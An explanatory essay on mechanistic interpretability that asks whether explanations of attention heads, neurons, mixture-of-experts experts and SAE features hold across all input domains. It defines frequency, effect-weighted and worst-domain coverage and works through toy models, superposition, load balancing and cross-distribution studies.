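# Checking that an audit has covered every input domain a component handles

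## What it means to cover a component's inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. Researchers usually pick one part, or a few, run the network on a set of inputs, and describe what the part does. Many hope that auditors will be able to use these explanations to judge whether an AI system is safe. An explanation used this way has to hold on every kind of input the part handles, but a test set may contain only one kind. Coverage is the share of a part's work, over a stated set of inputs, that an explanation predicts correctly.

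Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described a failure of coverage in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In the company's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at their behaviour on arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting patterns and began to piece together a partial story. But when he went back to the full training distribution, the whole range of text the models had trained on, "the story fell apart". All the components he thought he understood were doing other things, often as their main function.

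Olah calls this a very casual investigation and gives no figures, so it is an anecdote, though one from somebody who has looked inside a lot of networks. The failure is instructive because testing a thousand more sums would probably not have exposed it. He grants that his account was incomplete even for arithmetic, but that bothers him far less ("100x" less, he says) than having been misled about what the components do in general.

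### Heads, neurons, experts and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each position in the text, and each layer reads that list and adds its output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the stream after a layer as the sum of the stream before it, the output of the layer's attention module, and the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can examine what a single part contributed and remove it.

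The attention module consists of heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, mixes what the stream holds at those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the sequence A B C A B, for example, an induction head at the second B attends to C, the token that followed the first B, and so makes C more likely as the next token. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed pattern of values to the stream, scaled by that number.

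Some models replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, the experts of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the usual design. A router scores every expert for each token, converts the scores into probabilities and keeps only the few experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by that expert's probability. A typical layer has between 8 and 128 experts, most of which are not used for a given token. An MoE model therefore divides its inputs among its experts by design. Heads and neurons have no such built-in division, although training can produce one.

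The remaining kind of component is the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, which researchers construct. Individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large models. To separate the features, researchers train an SAE, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one input, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in the model's activations and tends to stand for one concept. However, Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may be illusory or may have no causal role, so a feature's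 label needs testing just as much as a neuron's.

Components here include heads, neurons, experts and SAE features. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together are supposed to produce some behaviour.

### What an explanation has to do

The standard way to learn whether a component matters is ablation. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, or with its average, or with the value it took on some unrelated input, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares the result with an untouched run. Barez and colleagues define the effect on an input x as

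s(x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with the component replaced),

where M is a score for the behaviour of interest, for instance the probability of the right answer.

People often conclude more from ablation than it establishes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, an experimenter can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. The experiment does not show that this layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding extends to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. For SAE features, a written description that predicts when a feature activates on fresh text is good evidence about when it activates, but no evidence yet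 about what it causes.

An explanation describes a component's behaviour precisely enough to predict what it will do on new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets the same standard, asking for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat an explanation of a neuron as a human-readable approximation of the function from an input to the neuron's activation. An explanation of an attention head would predict which token the head attends to and what it copies from that token.

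Coverage can't be computed without a precise description of the component, which is harder to write than it sounds. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that seems to pick out content the model has marked as relevant. Every example they checked fitted that loose description, but they were still not fully convinced, partly because they had no description precise enough to test against every example in the dataset and count the exceptions.

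*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) points out that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, so auditors can't expect perfect coverage. But they can find out how many inputs those are, which ones, and how much the component contributes on them.

### Three coverage measures

Coverage can be defined with two quantities. The first, w(x), is how much the component matters on input x, and the natural choice for it is |s(x)|, the absolute size of the ablation effect. The second, c(x), is 1 if the explanation correctly predicts the component's behaviour on x and 0 otherwise.

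Frequency coverage is the share of active inputs on which c(x) = 1. An expert is active when the router selects it, but a neuron needs an activation threshold. An attention head's weights add up to one on every input, so the auditor has to set a minimum effect below which the head counts as inactive.

Effect-weighted coverage is E[w·c] / E[w], where E is the average over a stated distribution of inputs. The denominator is the component's average effect, and the numerator is the part of that effect the explanation gets right. If the component matters equally on every active input and not at all on other inputs, this reduces to frequency coverage.

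Worst-domain coverage starts from a list of input domains, where a domain is a class of inputs that the component treats the same way. The auditor computes E[w·c] / E[w] within each domain and reports the lowest value.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A component is active on 10,000 inputs: 7,000 of prose, 2,500 of code and 500 of medical text. The explanation is right on 95% of the prose, 90% of the code and 4% of the medical text. Ablation shows that the component matters ten times as much on a medical input as on any other.

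| Domain | Active inputs | Predicted correctly | Weight per input | Total weight | Weight predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 7,000 | 6,650 | 1 | 7,000 | 6,650 |
| Code | 2,500 | 2,250 | 1 | 2,500 | 2,250 |
| Medical | 500 | 20 | 10 | 5,000 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,920 | | 14,500 | 9,100 |

Frequency coverage is 8,920 out of 10,000, or 89.2%. Effect-weighted coverage is 9,100 out of 14,500, or about 63%. Worst-domain coverage is 4%. All three figures are correct, but an audit that reported only the first would mislead most readers.

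Effect-weighted coverage depends heavily on the weight w(x). If the component mattered a hundred times as much on medical text, coverage would drop to about 18%. If it mattered a tenth as much, coverage would rise to 93%, and the medical failure would be close to harmless on this measure. So the quality of the ablation matters. Many behaviours run through several redundant pathways, as Barez and colleagues note, and w(x) comes out too small where another pathway takes over after an ablation. The score M also has to suit the audit's purpose. If the component mainly affects poetry, ablating it will barely change arithmetic accuracy. An audit over all kinds of text needs a more general measure, such as how much the ablation changes the full set of next-token probabilities.

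All of these figures also hold only for one mix of inputs. Suppose a hospital adopts the model and medical text rises from 5% of the component's active inputs to half, with prose and code keeping their relative proportions. Frequency coverage falls from 89% to about 49%, though neither the component nor the explanation has changed. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* proves more generally that shifting weight towards a rare region where the explanation is wrong reveals an error that was invisible on the original distribution, while the model itself performs as before. This is a good reason to adopt the rule in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) that every reported score must be an average over an input distribution the researcher has declared.

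The definitions themselves can give a high score to an explanation that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates on pets, and test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so it gets a perfect score on any measure that counts only active inputs, even though half of the animals don't activate the neuron. Frequency coverage can fail in the same way. Weighting by effect doesn't help, because inputs on which the component does nothing have a weight of zero. An auditor can set a strict rule for c(x), so that an explanation gets credit only for predicting how strongly the component responds or what it writes. The auditor can also separately check inputs where the explanation implies that the component should be idle.

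Published work also uses "coverage" in other senses. Barez and colleagues, for example, use "behavioural coverage" to mean the share of a behaviour's prompts on which the chosen components have a meaningful effect, whether or not anyone has explained those components correctly.

### Wrong, narrow, or never examined

A low figure, or a missing one, can come from three different faults, and each needs its own repair.

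An explanation may be wrong on the kind of input the researcher tested. If the explanation in the example had scored 40% on prose, the prose inputs alone would have shown it was wrong. Ordinary held-out testing, on fresh inputs of the same kind, catches this kind of error.

An explanation may be right on the inputs where the researcher tested it and useless on others. Olah's arithmetic story looks like an example. More testing on the same kind of input only makes the researcher more confident. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) describes the result as an illusion of understanding, which arises when researchers check an explanation only against the data that produced it. Stating which inputs the explanation applies to helps a little. "On prose and code, this head attends to the subject of the verb" is not false about medical text, because it applies only to prose and code. But in a calculation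 over all inputs, c(x) is still 0 for medical text.

An explanation can be too narrow for two reasons, and a coverage figure cannot distinguish them. The first is that the researcher has misidentified the one feature a neuron detects. Olah gives the example of a neuron that a researcher takes for a golden retriever detector but that actually detects U-shaped floppy ears on several breeds of dog. A better single description fixes this. The second is that the neuron is polysemantic, in which case it needs at least one more description, and perhaps several. In both cases the explanation would score high on retrievers and poorly on other inputs, so only examining the failures will show which problem it has.

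Lastly, the audit may never have examined the component. An auditor who perfectly explains thirty heads in a model with a thousand has no coverage figure for the other 970, so the thirty good scores don't measure the whole model. The remedy is to examine more components, or at least to report how much of the model's behaviour depends on the ones left out.

Readers often cannot tell which fault is present. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers frequently report results on carefully selected examples or samples from a narrow distribution, and may omit failure cases and coverage statistics.

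Olah is much more worried about explanations that hold only on narrow distributions than about global explanations with gaps in them, because he wants to know whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike those it has received so far. He uses an analogy from molecular biology. One could describe a set of proteins by listing which of them block which others in practice, or by listing how strongly each protein binds and working out the blocking from that. The first list is shorter and highlights what usually matters, but the second also lets one predict what will happen in combinations that nobody has yet seen.

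In the invented example, the explanation above scores 89%, 63% and 4%. A cruder explanation that is right 60% of the time in every domain would score 60% on all three measures. That is much lower on frequency coverage and slightly lower on effect-weighted coverage, but by Olah's reasoning the cruder explanation is still preferable, because its accuracy on familiar text is at least some guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar text. This preference seems right for a safety audit of a general-purpose model, but less obviously so for a model that will only ever process code, where an explanation that is correct on 90% of code is the better of the two.

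Olah still wants researchers to use the data. He compares studying a network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where a record of the program running is extremely useful. He accepts that researchers can make a lot of progress on that kind of understanding by focusing on a narrow distribution, and he says that his concerns could be misplaced.

### Where the list of domains comes from

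The example assumed that prose, code and medical text were the right domains. People sort text this way, but the component may sort its inputs quite differently. Lasy and colleagues call very narrow domains micro-domains. They say these may be topics or genres, but may equally be regions of the input space that need the same processing in the next layer. People might have no name for such a region.

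The categories of input that a component handles can be odd. Earlier work had identified one of the heads that Luger and colleagues examined as computing the width of the current line of text. By browsing examples from the full distribution, the researchers found that it also links the pieces of long words that the model's tokenizer has split, and the two halves of a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". When they tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, they found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. A sensible test plan would not have included a separate category for years after 1986.

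The choice of dataset can hide a domain just as well as the choice of categories. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For one neuron, the top sentences in a collection of questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, while in passages from Wikipedia they reported dated events. Either dataset alone would have supported a confident label. (The method looks only at the ten strongest sentences per dataset, so it reveals that a label is too narrow without revealing everything the neuron does.)

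The list of domains matters even more because worst-domain coverage depends on how the inputs are divided. If an auditor who had never thought of medicine as a separate domain counted the example's medical inputs as prose, the worst domain would score 57% instead of 4%. If the auditor also left out the effect weights, it would score 89%. Splitting a domain can lower the minimum score but never raise it, because a large domain's score is a weighted average of the scores of its parts. If every input becomes its own domain, any explanation with a single error on an active input scores zero. The measure is informative only when the boundaries between domains fall where the component's behaviour changes.

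Finding those boundaries is partly circular, since an auditor who knew where the component's behaviour changes would already have much of the explanation. In practice, the auditor has to develop the list of domains and the explanation together. The auditor draws inputs from the full distribution, looks at those where the component has a large effect and the explanation fails, and checks whether the failures have something in common. If they do, they become a new domain on the list. Luger and colleagues also plot a head's internal activations to see whether they fall into separate clusters, which they treat as a source of hypotheses and not as a test. Any list made this way may be missing a domain, which could make the true worst-domain coverage lower than the audit's figure but not higher.

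## Theory: why parallel components divide inputs among themselves

An auditor can miss a domain even in a model small enough to write out by hand. One example is a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and no MLP, applied to a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model's task is to predict the fourth letter from the first three. When the first letter is A, the fourth is T if the second is C and F if it is D. When the first letter is B, these answers are swapped.

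### Two heads and four strings

Neither of the first two letters is any help alone, because each of A, B, C and D leads to T half the time. Adding up separate evidence from the two letters doesn't work either. Suppose the model's preference for T over F were the sum of one number for the first letter (a) and one for the second (b). The four strings would require

a(A) + b(C) > 0 and a(B) + b(D) > 0, but
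a(A) + b(D) < 0 and a(B) + b(C) < 0.

The first line implies that the four numbers add up to more than zero, and the second that they add up to less.

Attention avoids this because positions compete for a head's weight. The head scores each position, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so a position that scores much higher than the others gets almost all the weight. A head at the letter Q can solve the task with the following scores.

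| Letter | Head 1 score | Head 1 writes | Head 2 score | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

On ACQ, head 1 attends only to C and writes T, while head 2 attends only to A and writes nothing. On BCQ, head 1 attends only to B, while head 2 attends to C and writes F.

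Suppose an auditor tests only strings that start with A. Ablating head 2 changes nothing, so the auditor records it as idle. Head 1 seems to follow a simple rule of attending to the second letter, then writing T for C and F for D. Both explanations are perfect on A-strings. But head 2 alone produces the output on B-strings, the only inputs where it matters, so the "idle" explanation has zero coverage there.

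The rule for head 1 is incomplete, and this is harder to catch. It predicts that the head will write T on BCQ, but the head writes nothing there. The rule would still score 100% on all three coverage measures, for the same reason that "animal" scored perfectly for the pet neuron. To find the mistake, the auditor has to check whether head 1 is active on B-strings. The rule is missing a condition on the first letter, from which head 1 never copies anything.

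A larger model could use the same mechanism. For example, a head that suggests related nouns in news articles might turn off in Python files by attending strongly to Python keywords and writing nothing. Nobody knows how common this is. Luger and colleagues want to find out how often heads attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, but so far they have studied one pair of tokens at a time, which cannot reveal competition between positions.

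The table is a hand-built solution, but training can produce a similar division. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer, two-head model trained on sequences that contain two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4. The model has to output a completion that depends on the pair. The two heads usually learned to attend to the numbers in opposite orders of priority. In one trained model, head 0 had the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and head 1 had the order 1, 4, 3, 2. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, head 0 attends to 3, which rules out a 2 and leaves the pairs (3,3), (3,4) and (3,1). Head 1 attends to 4, which rules out a 1 and leaves (4,4), (4,3) and (4,2). Only the pair of 3 and 4 fits what both heads attend to. But a single head with at least four dimensions could also solve this task, so the task alone did not force the division.

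### More micro-domains than components

Real text has far more than four strings, and a counting argument gives the simplest reason to expect components to divide it among themselves. Lasy and colleagues make this argument for a layer with E experts and D micro-domains. If D equals E, each expert can have its own micro-domain. If D is smaller, some experts share a micro-domain or go unused. If D is larger, at least one expert must handle D/E micro-domains or more. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer, so with 1,000 micro-domains, some expert must handle at least 32. The model sends each token to four experts, so if every micro-domain has a fixed set of four, the average expert handles 125.

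The premise that there are more micro-domains than experts (D > E) is hard to dispute if micro-domains are topics, since one can always divide topics more finely. It is less obvious if a micro-domain is a set of inputs that need the same processing, because many topics might then belong to one micro-domain. The argument also considers each expert separately, but there are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so each of the 1,000 micro-domains could have its own combination. Lasy and colleagues suggest that combinations may be easier to interpret than single experts. An auditor who explains one expert at a time would still face 125 micro-domains per expert.

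Counting also doesn't determine which micro-domains share an expert. One expert could handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, and "medical text" would then describe it well. Lasy and colleagues call this domain specialisation. They instead hypothesise superposed specialisation, in which an expert handles a collection of largely unrelated micro-domains. Domain specialisation would make auditing easier, because an explanation tested on anatomy would have a decent chance of working on diseases. Lasy and colleagues give interference and load balancing as their two reasons for expecting superposed specialisation.

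### Interference between features

A model that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles, so a reading of one feature picks up traces of others. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the recovered value of feature i in a small network as

ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ),

where fᵢ is the feature's true value, wᵢ is its direction, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The sum runs over all the other features j and is called interference.

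Suppose two features have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.2, each has strength 1 when active, and bᵢ is −0.2. If only the other feature is active, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so that feature leaves no trace. If only feature i is active, it gives 0.8. If both are active, it gives 1.0, the same as feature i alone at strength 1.2. So overlap does the most harm when features occur together. Two features that are each active on 1% of tokens coincide on one token in 10,000 if they are independent, but on one in 100 if they always occur together.

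*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the source of this argument, reports that small trained models keep correlated features at right angles where possible, and more readily let features overlap if they tend not to occur together. Lasy and colleagues apply this idea to experts. They argue that a router has an incentive to put dissimilar micro-domains in the same expert, because the expert can then apply a different transformation to each and will rarely need two at once.

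The argument about features may not carry over directly to experts, because an expert processes one token at a time. Two micro-domains interfere inside it only when both are active on the same token. Anatomy and surgery, for example, often appear on the same page, but if they seldom apply to the same token, one expert could handle both with little interference, and the pressure to separate them would be weak.

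A more serious objection is that interference can help. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in blocks of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so interference from one usually moves the reading of the other towards its correct value. When the network had only 200 dimensions, related words formed distinct clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when training penalised large weights. The penalty favours exploiting correlations because the squared weights then add up to only about the number of dimensions, whereas filtering out interference requires a total of roughly the number of features.

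*Toy Models of Superposition* had already noted a similar fallback, in which a model without room to keep correlated features at right angles places them close together. The interference argument may therefore predict that related micro-domains share a component when its capacity is tight. Prieto and colleagues studied directions inside a small autoencoder, not how tokens are assigned to experts, so their result applies to experts only by analogy, as does the argument it counts against. They also mention that the help depends on the correlations in the training data. When text combines words in unusual ways, the traces no longer line up with the signal, so a component could be less predictable than on ordinary text.

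Features sharing a neuron doesn't prove that a model is short of space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights can place several features on one neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there. A neuron may therefore represent two features by accident, and a theory of efficient packing won't predict which two.

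### Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers commonly add a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give it as

L = N Σ fᵢ pᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert.

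The penalty depends heavily on which tokens these averages include. Suppose a router picks one of four experts per token with full confidence, dividing code equally between experts 1 and 2, and prose equally between experts 3 and 4. Over an even mix of code and prose, every f and p is 1/4, so L = 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1, the minimum for a router this confident. Over code alone, two experts have f and p of 1/2 and the others have 0, so L = 4 × 2 × 1/4 = 2. If training computes the penalty on single-topic batches, this specialised router incurs twice the penalty of one that spreads code evenly over all four experts.

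Qiu and colleagues found that most open-source training frameworks computed the penalty over micro-batches, the few sequences that a group of processors handles at once. These sequences often come from one domain. Lasy and colleagues build their second argument on this, reasoning that if the penalty spreads each topic over all the experts, every expert receives pieces of many topics.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a possible mechanism. A router computes its scores by multiplying a token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, by a matrix P. Each hidden state in a batch can be written as μ + ξ, where μ is what the tokens share and ξ is what distinguishes that token. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified loss and small scores, Pμ adds almost the same amount to every expert's score when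 the router is near the minimum of the loss. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which experts are chosen, so what the tokens share has almost no effect on routing. In a batch containing only code, the shared part would include the fact that the tokens are code.

The argument fails when the penalty covers a diverse set of tokens. When Qiu and colleagues computed it over the global batch, which combines many micro-batches, their experts specialised clearly more by domain and their models predicted text better. To test whether diversity was responsible, they computed the penalty on random samples with as few tokens as a micro-batch but the topic mix of the global batch. In one comparison, average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 8.167 with micro-batches, 8.038 with the global batch and 8.041 with the small mixed samples, so nearly all of the gain came from the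 mix of topics.

Several recent models avoid the problem. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances its experts over the global batch, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL balance theirs mainly by adjusting the router's scores directly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) finds that experts specialise more by domain when balanced by adjusting the scores than with a balancing loss. Wang and colleagues saw no suppression of shared directions in two other models balanced in this way.

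Lasy and colleagues limit their argument to small batches, but oddly, their example is OLMoE, an open model trained with 4 million tokens per batch. That is a tiny fraction of its training data, but it is enough for about a thousand sequences of 4,096 tokens, which could cover many topics. The argument applies to OLMoE only if its developers computed the penalty on much smaller pieces of the batch.

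Even when a penalty scatters topics across experts, each expert can still have a single job. An expert that handled punctuation in every topic, for example, would be very simple to explain. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, perfectly balanced use is compatible with strong specialisation, because balance limits how much work each expert gets, not what it learns to do.

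### Several jobs without superposition

If a component does several jobs, later layers need a way to distinguish which job an output belongs to. A neuron cannot provide this by itself. Suppose a neuron responds at strength 3 both to years and to the second halves of long words, and always writes along the direction (1, 0). In both cases it adds (3, 0) to the residual stream, so later layers can separate the cases only with the help of other neurons. Luger and colleagues point out that this reliance on other neurons is superposition by definition.

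A head has a matrix of output weights, so it can write different outputs in different directions. It might add (3, 0) for a year and (0, 3) for a split word, and a later component that read only the first number would respond to years but not to split words. Such a head is polysemantic without any superposition. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this is true of their line-width head, which handles both years and split words. An expert contains many neurons, so it can also write in many directions and keep the outputs of several jobs separate.

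Superposition affects how much an auditor has to examine. If a head does several jobs without superposition, the auditor can in principle split it into separate units and explain each one. With superposition, one behaviour may be spread over several heads, so studying any one of them will give a partial answer at best. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

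Even toy examples are open to dispute. A commenter on the signal-token model argues that the task in an earlier two-head example from Anthropic split naturally into two parts, one for each head, and that the researchers had not thought of this split at first. Apparent superposition may just be an algorithm that nobody has understood yet.

### When the task fixes only the sum

In the four-string model, each head has a clear role. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) investigates when to expect this, using transformers trained on factored sequence processes (artificial data with several independent hidden parts).

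Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give a good example of such data, generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes emitted one of three symbols and two emitted one of four. The model received each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations as a single token, with no sign that it had five parts. To predict well, the model must track which state each process is likely to be in. This takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions if it tracks all the joint states, but only 5 × 2 = 10 if it tracks each process separately. The trained model used about 10, and represented each process in its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

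*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that the heads need not divide up in the same way, with one head per process, because the task fixes only the heads' combined contribution to each subspace. Suppose an earlier token should shift the model's estimate by 0.6 for process A and by 0.3 for process B. Two specialised heads could contribute (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.3), but two mixed heads contributing (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2) would give the same total. An auditor who tested the mixed heads only on process A would correctly credit them with two thirds and one third of the work on that process, but would not learn that both also serve process B.

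In the trained models, some heads specialised in one process, some combined with others to serve a single process, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the eigenvalues of the matrices that describe the data-generating process (its spectrum). *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) links these eigenvalues to the behaviour of heads. If an eigenvalue is 0.5, the influence of a past token halves with each step. If it is −0.5, the influence also changes sign at each step, and reproducing this takes more than one head because attention weights cannot be negative. Two processes in which this influence fades at the same rate could share one head, which would use a single attention pattern and write to both subspaces.

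*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) also presents a mathematical model in which the course of training matters. The heads start unspecialised, then align with different signals one after another. The model is meant to capture the observation that many heads in real transformers remain redundant and learn similar things.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* proposes a measure called effective subspace attention for cases where single heads are hard to interpret. It combines each head's attention pattern with what the head writes to a given subspace, which recovers the total across heads that the task determines. To use it, an auditor must know the subspaces. The researchers knew them because they had designed the data. In a real language model, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports only weak signs that heads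 that attend to the previous token read from different subspaces.

### Superposition in toy mixture-of-experts models

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested whether routing reduces the need for features to share components. Its models compress and then rebuild a list of features, most of which are zero on any one input. With 20 features, the paper compared a dense network of six hidden dimensions with three experts of two dimensions each, using a router to choose one expert per input. The dense network represented ten features and the experts eight. Any two features could interfere with each other in the dense network, but with routing, only features in the same expert could.

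Larger models with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total also showed less superposition as these dimensions were split between more experts. But the dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The experts had less superposition partly because they stored fewer features.

Not every expert represents a feature without superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with ten experts each, starting from standard random weights, and found that 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature this way, 387 represented exactly one and 152 represented two or more. Experts with exactly one such feature handled just under 10% of all inputs, 18% of the inputs that contained their feature, and 67% of the inputs that contained only that feature. In theory, a model could avoid superposition altogether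 by having a separate expert for every set of features that can occur together, but the number of experts grows fast. With 20 features and at most two active at a time, the model would need 190 experts.

Starting conditions strongly influenced the division. When the researchers set up a router to send particular features to an expert, that expert usually came to represent the most important of those features cleanly. This suggests that two models trained on identical data could divide their inputs differently, in which case an auditor could not safely reuse one model's list of domains for the other.

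Lasy and colleagues reply that these results don't contradict their claim, because the toy study measures how an expert represents its features, while their claim is about which inputs the router sends it. An expert could receive both legal citations and recipes and still represent them completely separately. The toy study also cannot test whether related features end up together, because its features are all independent of one another.

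### How often, and along which lines

None of this predicts how many jobs a typical head or expert has in a real model. That would require knowing how many micro-domains there are, how often they occur together and how much each one affects the training loss, and nobody has measured these for natural text. Olah expects the most important behaviours to get their own components and the rest to share more as they become less important. He adds that a component with one job is hard to distinguish from one with a main job and a few minor ones. This difficulty matters because an audit may depend on the minor jobs.

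Theory also doesn't specify how the inputs are divided. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by similar content or by the similar processing they need. A closing bracket in a program and a closing quotation mark in a novel have little content in common, but both end something that began earlier, so a model might well process them alike. They would then share an entry in a list of domains arranged by processing, but not in one arranged by topic.

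Wang and colleagues show that tokens with similar hidden states must get similar router scores, because the scores are a linear function of the hidden state, and they confirmed this in five models. Tokens with very different hidden states sometimes got similar scores too. An auditor can therefore expect an expert that handles one input to handle others with very similar hidden states, but has to examine the routing to find out what else the expert receives.

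## Studies that follow one component across all kinds of text

Researchers can't derive from theory how many jobs a real attention head or neuron has, so they run the model over a broad collection of text, ideally a sample of its training data, and record what one component does at each position. They then sort the cases into kinds of behaviour and compare the list with the label the component got from a study of a single task.

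The findings of these studies depend heavily on which cases the researchers read. The ten strongest activations in a collection take minutes to read and often seem to fit a tidy label, while a sample across all strengths takes longer to read and is messier. It also matters whether the researchers then ablate the component or only sort what it responds to.

### BERT, a four-layer transformer and GPT-2

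Bolukbasi and colleagues used an early version of this design on BERT in 2021. The neuron whose top sentences were questions about song meanings on Quora and reports of dated events on Wikipedia showed a third pattern in a collection of novels, where its top sentences described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

To find out how common this was, they annotated 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random ones. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

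The annotators also read the top sentences for 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and found patterns just as often (82%), so the data don't support the conclusion that each neuron does two or three jobs. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the effect to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten that lie furthest along any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood, and each dataset occupies its own neighbourhoods. The "neurons" here are the 768 entries in the list of numbers that represents a whole sentence in BERT's final layer, not MLP neurons.

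Another of their measurements is more relevant to coverage. They checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets at once. That 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, so some directions do have a meaning that holds across all four datasets, but most of the trends found in one dataset did not hold in all the others.

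In 2023, researchers studied attention head 1.4 (head 4 in layer 1, counting from zero) across the training text of a four-layer transformer with no MLPs. Within one kind of prompt, the head had already been seen to attend to the last few tokens in some places and act as an induction head in others. The researchers sampled 5,000 prompts of web text and code, yielding about 5 million rows of attention weights, one for each position in the text. A program assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row.

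The head's most common behaviour was attending to the last few tokens. Rows in which the head was idle were the next most common, followed by rows that the program could not classify. The program could not classify about 87% of rows for two tokens that consist of a new line and some indentation. After reading examples, the researchers believed that most of these rows showed another behaviour, in which the head attends from an indented new line to an earlier one with deeper indentation.

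They then wrote prompts to bring out three of the behaviours. At the position where each behaviour should occur, they made the head idle by forcing it to attend only to the marker at the start of the text.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, head normal | Correct top prediction, head idle | Mean probability of correct token, normal | Mean probability of correct token, idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
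| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Last few tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

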